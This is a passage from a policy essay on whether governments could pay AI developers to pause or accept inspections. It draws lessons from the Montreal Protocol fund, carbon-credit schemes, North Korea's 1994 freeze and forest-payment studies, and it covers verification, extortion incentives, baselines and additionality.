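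The last instalment was less than 9% of the price, so China would have forfeited only $13 million by breaking its promise in the final year. China had other reasons to comply, including the treaty itself and the money it expected for giving up the next group of chemicals. An AI developer in the last month of a pause might have no such reasons to keep its promise.

### Where the CFC-11 came from

Eleven years after China closed those plants, Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that somebody was apparently making the gas again. CFC-11 was mainly used in foam. Its concentration in the air had been falling steadily, but after 2012 it fell about half as fast. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11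 for decades, but those leaks could not easily explain an increase. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia.

Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced at least 40–60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They took readings from stations on an island off South Korea and a small Japanese island, and used models of the wind to work out where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody could trace the rest of the global increase with confidence, because most of the world had no station near enough.

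In *Blowing It* (2018), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 foam makers in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected foam factories, destroyed illegal production equipment and promised better monitoring. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues found that global CFC-11 emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level.

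The extra emissions from eastern China equalled about a sixth of the yearly output that the fund had paid China to end. The illegal output must have been larger, because foam holds most of its gas for years. The known factories, which the auditors had checked, had closed. The new gas came from producers outside the agreement, who had taken over part of the business of those the fund had bought out, a form of leakage within a single country. There is no public evidence that the central government approved of these new producers.

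By then China had received its payments for closing the plants, so the committee had none left to withhold under that deal. It still had some leverage, because in 2013 it had promised China up to $385 million to stop making hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the gases that had replaced many CFCs. A funder that is still paying the same recipient for further steps can respond to a breach of an earlier deal, even if the breach is discovered after that deal has been paid in full.

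Detection took about five years. This was tolerable for the ozone layer, since a few years of extra emissions delay its recovery only slightly, but five years of undetected AI training could cover several generations of models. CFC-11 also spreads through the air, so scientists in Hawaii or South Korea can measure it without China's permission. An AI agreement would lack this advantage because a training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

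Even with that advantage, the treaty's members still struggle to check one another. IISD, a think tank that follows environmental talks, says countries report lower emissions of HFC-23 than scientists infer from the air. HFC-23 is a by-product of making other gases, and factories once earned carbon credits for destroying it. The handling of such discrepancies was among the more contentious subjects at the November 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Members also want measuring stations in regions that have none. A year later, countries that might host them were still worried about legal responsibility and control of their data, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

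### Trade bans and cheap substitutes

The economist Scott Barrett gives the fund only part of the credit for the treaty's success. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that the treaty worked because it changed what countries gained by joining, and that its restrictions on trade with non-members were central to this. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling to them. They also banned imports of certain goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. Countries that stayed out therefore lost more markets as others joined. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that a main purpose of the restrictions was to keep manufacturers from moving to a country that had not signed.

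Barrett also stresses that the benefits of cutting CFC use far exceeded the costs. He cites an American government estimate that the United States would gain about $1.36 trillion from cutting its own use, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. By that estimate, the cuts were worth about 65 times what they cost, even if no other country took part. The rich countries therefore had good reason to stop without being paid, and they did. Substitutes also helped, and in London a group of governments that wanted to end CFC use by 1997 said they were convinced that better alternatives were available.

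The payments may have helped bring developing countries into the treaty, but the timing alone can't show how much they added, because the trade bans were tightening in the same years. India and China stayed out while the treaty had trade restrictions but no fund, and both joined after the fund existed. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 13 developing countries that joined in the year after London. The ban on buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty began only in 1990, and the ban on selling to them came later.

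The bans would probably have been less effective without the fund. India and China had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. A coalition that tried to shut out a third of mankind over a rule that mainly suited rich countries might well have backed down. The fund addressed the complaint that the treaty was unfair, and it paid for changes that a poor country might have promised but been unable to afford. The money did not have to compensate China for everything it would lose by signing, because China would also have lost something by staying out.

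A coalition could try the same combination in AI, with two important differences. The first is that some AI proposals depend on a kind of measure that the Montreal members rejected. The members had considered banning goods that outsiders made with CFCs but that contained none, such as electronic circuits cleaned with the chemicals, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues propose a ban on goods made with uncertified AI, which would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because an inspector at a port cannot tell whether AI designed a machine part.

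The lack of a substitute matters more. A company that gives up the most capable general-purpose model cannot buy a harmless one that does everything the dangerous one would have done. Narrower systems can serve some of the same uses, and research may produce safer designs. Until it does, a developer that gives up a dangerous capability also loses the product that depends on it.

### What the fund's method could price in AI

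Much of the fund's procedure would suit payments for tests and inspections. Suppose a government pays a developer to admit six outside evaluators for a year. The bill might be $20 million, made up of $3 million for the evaluators' pay, $2 million for secure offices, $5 million for the time of the developer's own staff and $10 million for computing power. Developers buy all of these anyway, so an outsider can check the prices. A committee could refuse to pay for tests that the developer already runs, and could subtract the value to the developer of learning about any security flaws the evaluators find.

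It would be harder to judge whether $20 million was a good price. The ozone fund could divide the cost of each project by the kilograms of chemicals it removed, adjusted for how much damage each chemical does to ozone. AI has no such unit. Computing power is easy to count, but a hundred hours of evaluation may uncover a serious danger or nothing at all, and an invoice can't show what the secrets exposed by an inspection are worth.

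A delay is much harder to price. Some of its costs are ordinary, such as wages for idle engineers and rent on idle machines. Lost sales are less certain, but they have a rough ceiling. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. A pause in training would not stop the company selling its existing models, so the sales it lost during a one-month pause should be well below $5.8 billion. That ceiling does not include sales the company might lose later because a rival got ahead.

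Even so, it is about as large as all the money the ozone fund has ever had available. The budgets that the Multilateral Fund lists for 1991–2026 add up to $6.2 billion. That total counts some money twice, because unspent funds carry over from one budget to the next. The budget for 2021–2023, for example, was $540 million, of which $475 million was new, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*. In November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over. An expert panel had estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the negotiations.

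| | Amount, not adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|
| Closing China's CFC production, 1999–2010 | $150 million |
| The fund's budget for 2027–2029 | $695 million |
| One month of OpenAI's reported revenue | $5.8 billion |
| All the fund's budgets, 1991–2026 | $6.2 billion |
| First month of delay for a $1 trillion laboratory that slows down alone, in Gan's model | $27.5 billion |

At its reported revenue rate, OpenAI takes in about as much in 19 hours as the ozone fund agreed to pay to close China's CFC industry. The fund never had to agree on a price as large as AI restraint would require. Governments might still be able to afford that price, since they spend far more on other things.

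The last row of the table is the most troublesome, because most of that sum is the value of the competitive position the laboratory loses. No accountant can check that value, because it depends on how close the rivals are, how much the winner will earn, and whether there will be a single winner. The ozone fund could compare one refrigerator factory's claim with dozens of others, but no two frontier developers are in the same situation.

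The Montreal Protocol made up for lost position with time rather than money. The fund's list of costs includes nothing to compensate a country for having industrialised late, but developing countries could go on increasing their use of CFCs for ten years, up to 0.3 kilograms per person, while richer countries cut theirs. The equivalent in AI would be to let a laggard keep training until it came closer to the leader. Plan A does something similar by letting China close much of the gap in algorithms. Even though no money changes hands, this would be a large concession for a payer that fears any laboratory reaching a dangerous capability.

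If all laboratories slow down together, none loses ground to the others, which removes most of the problem at a lower cost. The remaining cost in Gan's model is still an estimate, but it comes only from receiving profits later, and lenders routinely price such delays. A payer that wants a slowdown would therefore do better to secure equal limits first, and then negotiate payment for idle staff, idle machines and late income. Something like the fund's list of costs could work for that negotiation.

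## Does an offer to pay encourage threats?

The ozone fund's cut-off date kept anyone from building a CFC factory just to claim the money. Anyone paying for AI restraint would have to guard against similar behaviour. A developer could announce a dangerous project it did not want to build and offer to drop it for a fee. It could enlarge a project it did want, so that it had more to give up when negotiations began. Or it could delay a safety pause it already planned until somebody paid for it.

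These three behaviors differ in what the developer would do if payment were impossible. A developer that was only making a threat would drop the project. One that had enlarged its project would run a smaller one, and one that was holding out for money would already have paused. Only the threat is extortion in the ordinary sense. A company could enlarge a project or postpone a pause without considering it dishonest, so both are probably more common than outright threats.

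### The early dispute over extortion

In Coase's example, a rancher accepts money to keep a third steer out of his herd, and Coase assumes that the rancher wanted the steer. In *The World(s) in the Model(s)*, the historian of economics Steven Medema (2014) traces the objection back to Stanislaw Wellisz, who suggested in 1964 that people might threaten to start a harmful business just to collect a bribe.

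Suppose buying another steer would lose the rancher $1 and destroy $3 of the farmer's crops. If the rancher couldn't ask for money, he wouldn't buy it. But if he can convince the farmer that he will buy it anyway, the farmer may pay him nearly $3 not to, even though not buying it costs him nothing.

In 1971 the economist G. A. Mumey argued that such threats undermine Coase's conclusion. People will spend effort and money making their threats believable, so who holds the legal right affects how they use resources as well as who ends up richer. Harold Demsetz replied in 1972, and again in 1978, that extortion is a problem of monopoly. A farmer will not pay a rancher much if he can rent land beside a different one. Making ranchers pay for damage would not remove the problem, because a farmer could then threaten to plant crops in the path of the cattle.

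Demsetz's answer is less reassuring for AI, because a worried government can't move its population out of range of the few frontier developers. His point about the law suggests that liability for AI harms would not end strategic threats altogether.

The dispute ran through the 1970s without a clear winner. Medema (2014), in *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’*, finds that each writer's verdict depended on the assumptions in that writer's model. Assumptions about information were among the most important. In a later survey, Medema (2020) concludes that the Coase theorem holds only if everybody knows everybody else's preferences and circumstances, a condition that in effect rules out threats. A farmer who knew that the steer would lose money would see that the rancher was bluffing, but no government knows a laboratory's plans that well.

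Bluffing may also be profitable in the long run, even when carrying out a threat is not. If the rancher loses $1 by buying the steer once, and this persuades ten other neighbours to pay him $2 each, he is $19 better off. A payer can also build a reputation, by refusing to pay anyone to drop a project that makes no commercial sense. In AI, though, the profitable projects are already the worrying ones, so a company has little need to invent others.

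Private information distorts bargaining even without threats. Medema cites a proof by political scientist Richard McKelvey and economist Talbot Page that when each side can hide what it knows from the other, even the best outcome of bargaining favours whoever holds the right. If polluters hold the right to pollute, too much pollution remains. A payer that doesn't know what a pause would cost a developer should therefore expect to buy less restraint than would be best for the two of them together.

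In 1966 David Bramhall and Edwin Mills made a separate objection, that paying polluters raises their profits and so attracts more polluters, even if nobody makes a threat. The lawyer Guido Calabresi had raised the same worry in 1965, but Medema reports that he withdrew it three years later, having decided that the parties would bargain with the newcomers too. Such bargaining may preserve the theorem, but it is expensive for the payer. In the worked example, the price of a pause was 20 units. If five more laboratories started projects to qualify, the payer would owe another 100 units for safety it would otherwise have had for free.

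### Why nobody pays for a forest that is still standing

In *The market for conservation and other hostages* (2016), the economist Bård Harstad found that payment for restraint can fail even when nobody bluffs, hides anything or builds more in order to be paid. He considers an owner who is tempted to use up something that a buyer would rather keep, such as a tropical forest. The buyer only wants the forest to remain standing, so it has no reason to pay while the owner conserves it. But the owner conserves the forest only if they expect to be paid.

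If the buyer were certain to pay next year, the owner would wait, so the buyer could safely put off paying. If the buyer were never going to pay, the owner would cut the trees at once, so the buyer would want to pay first. The buyer therefore can't keep to either plan once the owner knows about it. In the stable outcome, there is some chance each year that the buyer pays and some chance that the owner cuts, so the owner sometimes cuts before the buyer has paid.

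The rates follow from what each side gains and loses by waiting. Let V be the buyer's loss if the forest goes, p the price, c the owner's gain from cutting, and r the interest rate, with p above c and below V. If the buyer waits a year, it saves the interest on the price, which is rp. It also runs a risk, q, that the owner cuts, which would leave it worse off by V − p than if it had paid. The buyer is willing either to pay or to wait only if these are equal:

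q × (V − p) = r × p, so q = rp/(V − p)

An owner who waits a year forgoes the interest on the gain from cutting, rc. In return it has a chance, b, of receiving p instead of c:

b × (p − c) = r × c, so b = rc/(p − c)

The fuller working paper, *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013), gives the same two rates for the case where guarding the forest would cost the buyer and the owner the same amount.

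With interest at 5%, a forest worth 100 to the buyer, a price of 20 and a gain from cutting of 10, the owner cuts at a rate of 1.25% a year and the buyer pays at a rate of 5%. Payment is four times as likely to come first, so the forest is lost in one case in five. On average it takes 16 years for either to happen. The price makes a great difference:

| Price | Owner cuts, per year | Buyer pays, per year | Chance that the forest is lost |
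|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.7% | 25% | 3% |
| 20 | 1.25% | 5% | 20% |
| 50 | 5% | 1.25% | 80% |

A high price hurts the forest in two ways. It makes the buyer more reluctant to pay, so the buyer will pay only if the danger of losing the forest is greater. It also makes the owner more patient, so the buyer can come forward less often.

The delay doesn't save the buyer anything. Because the buyer is indifferent between paying and waiting, its average cost is 20, the same as if it had paid on the first day. The owner gets 10 on average instead of 20. A buyer that could commit to paying at once would be no worse off, and the forest would survive.

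Harstad mentions a case from the Solomon Islands, where villagers agreed to protect bottlenose dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute, a conservation group. The villagers received little of the money and killed as many as 900 dolphins.

### What the owner gains by looking dangerous

The owner in this model has no reason to make the forest more valuable to the buyer. The buyer might agree to a higher price, but it would come forward less often, leaving the owner's expected income unchanged. The owner does gain from anything that makes cutting more profitable, such as a new road to the timber. If the gain from cutting rises from 10 to 15 and the price stays at 20, the buyer comes forward at a rate of 15% a year instead of 5%, and the owner's expected income rises from 10 to 15. An offer to pay can therefore encourage a harmful activity before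 any deal exists, because the owner builds the road even though it may never cut a tree.

The AI equivalent of the road might be a half-finished data centre or a trained team waiting to start. Either would make resuming work more profitable and so lead a payer to negotiate sooner.

In Harstad's model, an owner who starts to care about the forest also does slightly worse, because the owner is less tempted to cut and the buyer can delay paying. A laboratory that expects to negotiate over a pause therefore has a reason to hide its fears. This is a problem for a payer that has funded research to alarm the laboratory, because the laboratory may be convinced and not admit it.

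A government that announces how frightened it is may also end up paying a higher price for less safety. If the forest becomes worth 200 to the buyer and the price stays at 20, the chance of losing it falls to 10%. But if the two sides negotiate and the owner gets the same share of the larger surplus as before, the price rises to about 31 and the chance of loss rises to 28%.

### More buyers, and renting instead of buying

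Harstad finds that several worried governments acting separately protect the forest less well than one would. Each hopes that another will pay, so each needs a greater danger to make it act. With two buyers who each value the forest at 100, the owner in the example cuts at 1.9% a year instead of 1.25%, and the chance of loss rises from 20% to 27%. With five buyers, the chance of loss is 31%. The rate at which somebody pays does not change.

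This arrangement is fragile, because as soon as one buyer becomes slightly keener than the others, they do best by leaving the buying to it. That leaves a single active buyer, with the same one-in-five chance of loss as before, while the rest benefit from the forest without paying. A common fund with fixed shares, like the ozone fund, could avoid this by acting as one buyer, as long as its members' combined wealth and worry did not push up the price.

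The buyer can also rent, paying the owner to conserve the forest for a fixed period, but the difficulty then returns each time a lease ends. With five-year leases at an equivalent price, the formulas give about a 5% chance of losing the forest in each gap between leases, and about a 42% chance over ten gaps. Longer leases reduce the risk because they leave fewer gaps.

A buyer must protect what it has bought. Harstad concludes that renting is better than buying if and only if the owner would gain a lot by using up the resource and protecting it would cost the buyer a lot. He thinks this explains why governments own national parks at home but pay for forests abroad by the year.

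On this reasoning, payers would nearly always buy restraint in AI for a fixed period at a time, because the gains from going ahead are large and a payer can hardly take over and guard a foreign company's engineers and computers. The payer should then open talks on the next contract well before the current one ends. A laboratory with three months left on a pause and no offer for the following year has good reason to prepare to resume.

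### A laboratory that has already paused

Suppose a laboratory pauses without payment, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, and a government considers paying it to stay paused. As in the forest example, the laboratory would gain $10 billion by resuming, the government puts the expected harm at $100 billion, and both would accept a price of $20 billion. Officials have no urgent reason to spend that money while the laboratory stays paused. If the laboratory had been hoping for compensation, it would learn that officials act only when they see a risk that it will resume.

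If the laboratory instead paused because of its own fears, and it values the pause at more than the $10 billion, it will stay paused without payment, so the government should not pay. Offering to pay could even do harm, because the next laboratory that was about to pause might refuse to do so until it is offered the same terms.

Resuming work is also easier to reverse than felling a forest. A government can still make an offer a month after the laboratory restarts, unless the laboratory has already developed the dangerous capability. This makes a short wait less risky for both sides and may encourage the laboratory to restart a little at a time. In Harstad's version with a divisible forest, the owner cuts a small part each year instead of risking the whole forest at once. A pause could shrink in the same way, as one project after another is exempted.

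The model takes the forest and its owner as given, and Harstad acknowledges that he leaves out the incentive to take hostages in the first place. It therefore cannot show how many laboratories would start work in order to be paid. It also depends on the buyer being free to avoid negotiations. If the buyer had to meet the owner, they would agree immediately. Governments could use this by committing in advance to open talks within, say, 30 days of any laboratory declaring a pause, and to pay a published rate if the pause met certain conditions.

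### When the waste was worth more than the product

The clearest evidence that payment can expand a harmful activity comes from the carbon credit market. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, companies in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23 and sell them to richer countries that had to meet emission targets. According to a Macmillan textbook, destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits.

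Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and 3% as much waste gas, or 300 tonnes. Destroying the waste gas would earn about 3.5 million credits a year, worth €35 million at €10 each. Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) put the cost of equipping a factory to do this at only a couple of million dollars.

The law scholar Michael Wara estimated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that buyers would spend about €4.7 billion by 2012 on credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerant. Destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. He calculated that a factory could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

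The scheme's officials had foreseen the danger, so they admitted only factories that had run for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. They limited credits to each factory's past output and capped the waste that could earn credits at 3% of the refrigerant produced. These rules stopped people from building new factories for the credits, but a factory could still profit by keeping its output and waste close to the limits.

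Some factories apparently produced extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it. Lambert Schneider (2011), in *Perverse Incentives under the CDM*, compared the factories' monitoring records for periods when they could and could not earn credits. Some had produced less waste gas when it earned them nothing, and demand for refrigerant is hard to credit for the difference. Many factories could have lowered their waste rate through better management, but they would have lost money by doing so. Later in 2011, CDM officials cut the allowed waste rate from 3% to 1%.

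Events in Russia came close to a controlled test of the limits. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia*, studied factories in a related scheme, some of which destroyed SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas. Once the rules let them earn credits by producing more waste gas, every project raised its waste to levels never seen before. The factories and their products had stayed much the same, and the main change was that extra waste had become profitable.

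The credits also gave governments a reason to delay regulation. A project could earn credits only for reductions that would not have happened anyway, so a law requiring factories to destroy the gas would have put the income at risk. China had a direct interest in that income because it took 65% of the revenue from HFC-23 credits. In 2016, after the credits had lost most of their value, India ordered its manufacturers to destroy the gas at their own expense. It might have done so earlier if nobody had been paying, but the timing alone does not prove this.

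In 2011 the European Union, the largest market for the credits, decided to stop accepting them from 2013. That November, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, an official of China's carbon-credit fund told a conference in Singapore that factories would stop burning the gas if they could no longer sell the credits. The agency called this blackmail, but the official may only have been predicting what companies would do without the money. The EU went ahead with its ban.

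Kieran Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in Global Emissions of HFC-23 Despite Near-Total Expected Reductions*, found that emissions of the gas reached a record in 2018, when China and India were reporting that they had almost eliminated theirs. So the end of the credits may well have led some factories to release the gas, but that does not mean the EU should have kept paying 47 times the cost of destroying it.

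### Paying North Korea to freeze its reactors

North Korea's nuclear programme is a better test for threats between states. The country had run a small reactor at Yongbyon since 1986, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The United States considered bombing the site before former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang and helped restart negotiations.

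Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the Yongbyon reactor, the construction of two larger reactors, and the plant that separated plutonium from spent fuel. It left the fuel rods in storage and let international inspectors watch the frozen sites. In return, the United States promised to arrange for North Korea to get two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003. These reactors were less suited to making weapons and would have a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. North Korea would also receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was ready.

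Congress disliked the deal and was slow to provide money for the oil, so shipments often arrived late. The reactors fell much further behind. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of them, at a cost of more than $4 billion. The consortium that the three countries set up did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

Two months later American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, another way to make material for a bomb. North Korea denied having admitted it. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and restarted the reactor in February. It tested its first bomb in 2006. Neither of the promised reactors was finished.

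The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. North Korea never completed the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Compared with that, several hundred million dollars of oil was cheap. But the deal covered only particular sites and a particular technology, and North Korea pursued the bomb by another route. It also kept the means to restart what it had frozen, and in 2007 it sold some of the same restraint again, agreeing to disable the Yongbyon plants in return for the equivalent of a million tonnes of oil.

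North Korea evidently wanted nuclear weapons, and it began work on its reactor long before anyone offered money, so it would be wrong to conclude that it built its programme to extract payment. But the steps it took in 1993 and 1994 made its threat more immediate and led the United States to negotiate.

In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe explains when a state that could build a nuclear bomb, but hasn't, can get others to pay it to hold back. It must convince them that it will build the bomb if they don't pay and that it will stop if they do. Others won't believe the threat if the state has very little technology, and they won't believe the promise if the bomb is nearly finished. The state's bargaining position is strongest somewhere in between.

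Volpe's argument suggests that the best time to buy AI restraint is after a developer becomes able to build a dangerous system but before it builds one. A company with a few hundred chips has no such ability to give up, and if a company that has trained a dangerous model offers to delete it, the buyer has to trust that no copy remains. In nuclear programmes, the stage in between can last for years because separating plutonium and enriching uranium require large industrial plants. In AI, it might last only one or two generations of models, leaving little time to negotiate a price.

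A payer that deals only with developers at that stage also rewards them for reaching it. It is uncertain how strongly developers would respond to that reward. Japan, Germany and Brazil have all had much of the technology needed for a bomb, but they did not respond to the oil sent to North Korea by demanding payment to go without one. They had alliances, trade and reputations to protect. An established AI company has similar reasons to avoid open threats, but an isolated state might not.

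### What kept the incentives in check

A fixed list of eligible factories and a fixed past baseline did the most to stop expansion. In both the carbon-credit scheme and the ozone fund, nobody could earn money from a factory built after the cut-off date. The Russian factories show what can happen when participants earn more by producing more. For AI, a payer could list the developers and data centres that existed on a date before it announced the scheme, and base payment on their computing power on that date.

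A baseline does less to discourage factories from making extra waste within its limit, as Schneider's records show. The price matters more for that waste. If buyers had paid close to the cost of destroying HFC-23, a factory would have gained almost nothing by making more of it. Wara argued for paying the factories' costs directly, and the ozone fund now pays for destroying HFC-23 based on the incremental cost.

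The same arithmetic applies to computer chips. Suppose it costs a company $8,000 a year to own an AI chip and leave it idle. If a payer offers $8,000 a year for each idle chip, the company gains nothing by buying more chips. If the payer offers $30,000, the company makes $22,000 a year on every chip it buys and leaves idle. A low price also helps in Harstad's model, where the chance of losing the forest falls from 20% to 3% when the price drops from 20 to 12.

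These remedies depend on a payee whose costs are fairly easy to observe and who cannot walk away. North Korea did not fit that description. The price it asked had little to do with the cost of idling its reactors, and no list of frozen sites could cover a plant that the payers did not know about. A proud or isolated government would be the hardest to hold to a cost-based price for AI restraint, because it would be giving up power in return for payment.

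Past baselines would also go out of date much faster in AI than in refrigeration. If a developer's computing power doubled every year, the chips it owned on the cut-off date would be only a quarter of its total two years later. A payer could then move the date forward, but developers would learn to buy chips before the next one. It would be safer to keep the original date and require newer data centres to follow the same limits without payment. A government can impose that rule on domestic companies but would have to negotiate it with a foreign state, which may object that the date locks in its rival's lead.

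## Would the restraint have happened anyway? The record of forest payments

A payer can fix a cut-off date, keep the price close to cost and never face a threat, yet still get nothing for its money if the payee would have held back anyway. Governments, charities and companies that pay to keep tropical forests standing have faced this problem for about twenty years. Researchers have checked the results of these payments with a randomised trial, national statistics and satellite images of dozens of projects. Forest loss halved in the best case, and in many others it hardly changed.

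### How REDD+ pays for uncut trees

REDD+ stands for "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation". It began in 2005 as a United Nations scheme under which richer countries reward poorer ones for losing less forest than expected. Hundreds of separate projects use the same name and sell carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their own emissions. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air.

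The payment depends on how far actual forest loss falls below a baseline, which is an estimate of the loss without the scheme. Satellites can measure the actual loss, but nobody can check the baseline directly, because the same forest cannot be both inside and outside the scheme.

Suppose a project protects 10,000 hectares of forest for five years. Its baseline is that farmers would clear 500 hectares without the project. They clear only 100, so the project claims to have saved 400. If they would have cleared only 300 without it, the project saved 200, and the other half of its claim lacks additionality. If timber dealers who can no longer buy there clear 60 hectares in the next valley, leakage cuts the saving to 140.

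Permanence is how long the saving lasts. Contracts with landowners usually run for three to five years, according to *Incentives are effective but insufficient to halt smallholder deforestation*, a study of the Colombian Amazon. If farmers clear everything they had spared as soon as the payments stop, the payer has only postponed the loss. That is a poor result for a forest but might be a good one in AI, where a payer may only want a delay.

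### Why the safest owners sign up first

An owner who never meant to cut any trees gives up nothing by promising not to, and will accept any price. Suppose a buyer enrols 100 hectares at $10 each, and 80 of them belong to owners like that. The buyer spends $1,000 to save 20 hectares, or $50 per hectare saved.

Bargaining for a lower price can make this worse. If the owners of the other 20 hectares would earn $8 a hectare by cutting, an offer of $5 enrols only the 80 safe hectares and saves no forest. Economists call this adverse selection. Auctions are prone to it too. In Germany's coal auctions, the owner of a power station that was about to close anyway could afford to make the lowest bid.

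Self-selection also affects where projects are located. A project developer who wants cheap land and little conflict tends to choose remote forest, which few people were going to clear.

### A lottery in western Uganda

In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) created the missing baseline by choosing at random which villages would be offered payments. They studied 121 villages in a part of Uganda where private owners were clearing forest quickly. In 60 of them, a local conservation group offered the owners 70,000 Ugandan shillings ($28) a year for each hectare of forest they left standing. The other 61 villages received no offer, so the researchers could use them to estimate how much forest would have been cleared without payments.

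Owners had to enrol all their forest, so they could not protect one patch and cut another. Monitors made spot checks, and the group paid in cash at the end of each year. A typical owner had two hectares and could earn $56 a year, about 5% of the average household's income. The researchers ordered satellite images sharp enough to show individual trees, one set from before the two-year programme and another from about 18 months into it.

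Tree cover fell by 9.1% in the villages without payments and by 4.2% in the villages with them. Jayachandran and colleagues measured whole villages, so their result includes any cutting that owners moved to a neighbour's land. Unpaid villages close to paid ones lost no more trees than those further away. But timber and charcoal from the area are sold in a national market, and the researchers could not rule out extra cutting elsewhere in Uganda.

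Only 32% of owners enrolled. The researchers calculated that if these had been the owners least likely to cut trees, the programme would have saved no forest, even though participants kept their promises. In fact, those who enrolled seem to have been slightly more likely to cut than the rest. Luck had a lot to do with who joined, because about three-quarters of those who stayed out had not heard of the programme, did not understand it or had trouble signing up. A better-advertised scheme might have attracted more owners who were unlikely to cut.

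The programme paid an average of $37.80 per eligible owner, enrolled or not, and saved about a third of a hectare of forest per eligible owner. That is about $116 per hectare saved, roughly twice what it paid an owner to protect one hectare for two years. The buyer in the example above paid five times the nominal price.

Nobody measured what happened after the payments ended, and the value of the programme depends heavily on it. Jayachandran and colleagues compared its climate benefit with its full cost under three assumptions:

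| What owners do after the last payment | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|
| Cut everything they had spared at once | 0.8 |
| Cut 50% faster than normal until they catch up | 2.4 |
| Go back to cutting at the normal rate | 14.8 |

The payments also left some people outside the contract worse off. Owners guarded their land more closely and let fewer landless neighbours gather firewood, according to J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services to Enhance Conservation*. Making the payments conditional was probably essential, since unconditional payments did not reduce deforestation in another African trial, cited in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, 2022).

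### How projects sold more than they saved

Most carbon-credit projects had no lottery, and their developers wrote the baselines. A developer picked a "reference area" that was supposed to resemble the project, measured past clearing there, and used a model to predict how much forest would be cleared inside the project area without the project. The prediction typically stood for ten years. The environmental scientist Thales West told Eos, for *REDD+ results and realities*, that the more clearing a developer predicted, the more credits the project could sell.

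In 2020, West and others examined 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. The projects' baselines did not properly account for the government's success in reducing deforestation, according to Mongabay's *REDD+ carbon and deforestation cuts in Amazon overestimated* (2020). The projects were claiming credit for a fall in deforestation that was happening across the region.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to six other countries using a method called synthetic control. For each project, the study combined several unprotected areas whose earlier forest loss had followed the same path as the project's, then used later clearing in the combined areas as the baseline.

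West and colleagues found some evidence of reduced deforestation at only six of the 26 sites they analysed. The projects with published baselines had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers found support for only 5.5 million, or 6.2%. Buyers had already used 14.6 million of these projects' credits to offset emissions, nearly three times the number the researchers found support for.

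Overestimating a project's effect does more harm when the buyer is offsetting its emissions. A donor wastes some money, but a company that buys a credit for a reduction that didn't happen also emits a tonne that it might otherwise have cut.

### The objections to West's figures

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group of Verra, the organisation that certified the credits. Their objections still deserve an answer because they are specific.

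They argued first that the satellite data hid successes. An earlier study had found that, in dry African woodland, a satellite product detected 19% of real clearing and wrongly reported clearing on 8% of intact forest. At those rates, a project that saved 100 hectares would appear to have saved 11, because the errors shrink any difference between two sites to 11% of its true size (19% minus 8%). In wet forest, where the data are much better, the same project would appear to have saved about 83.

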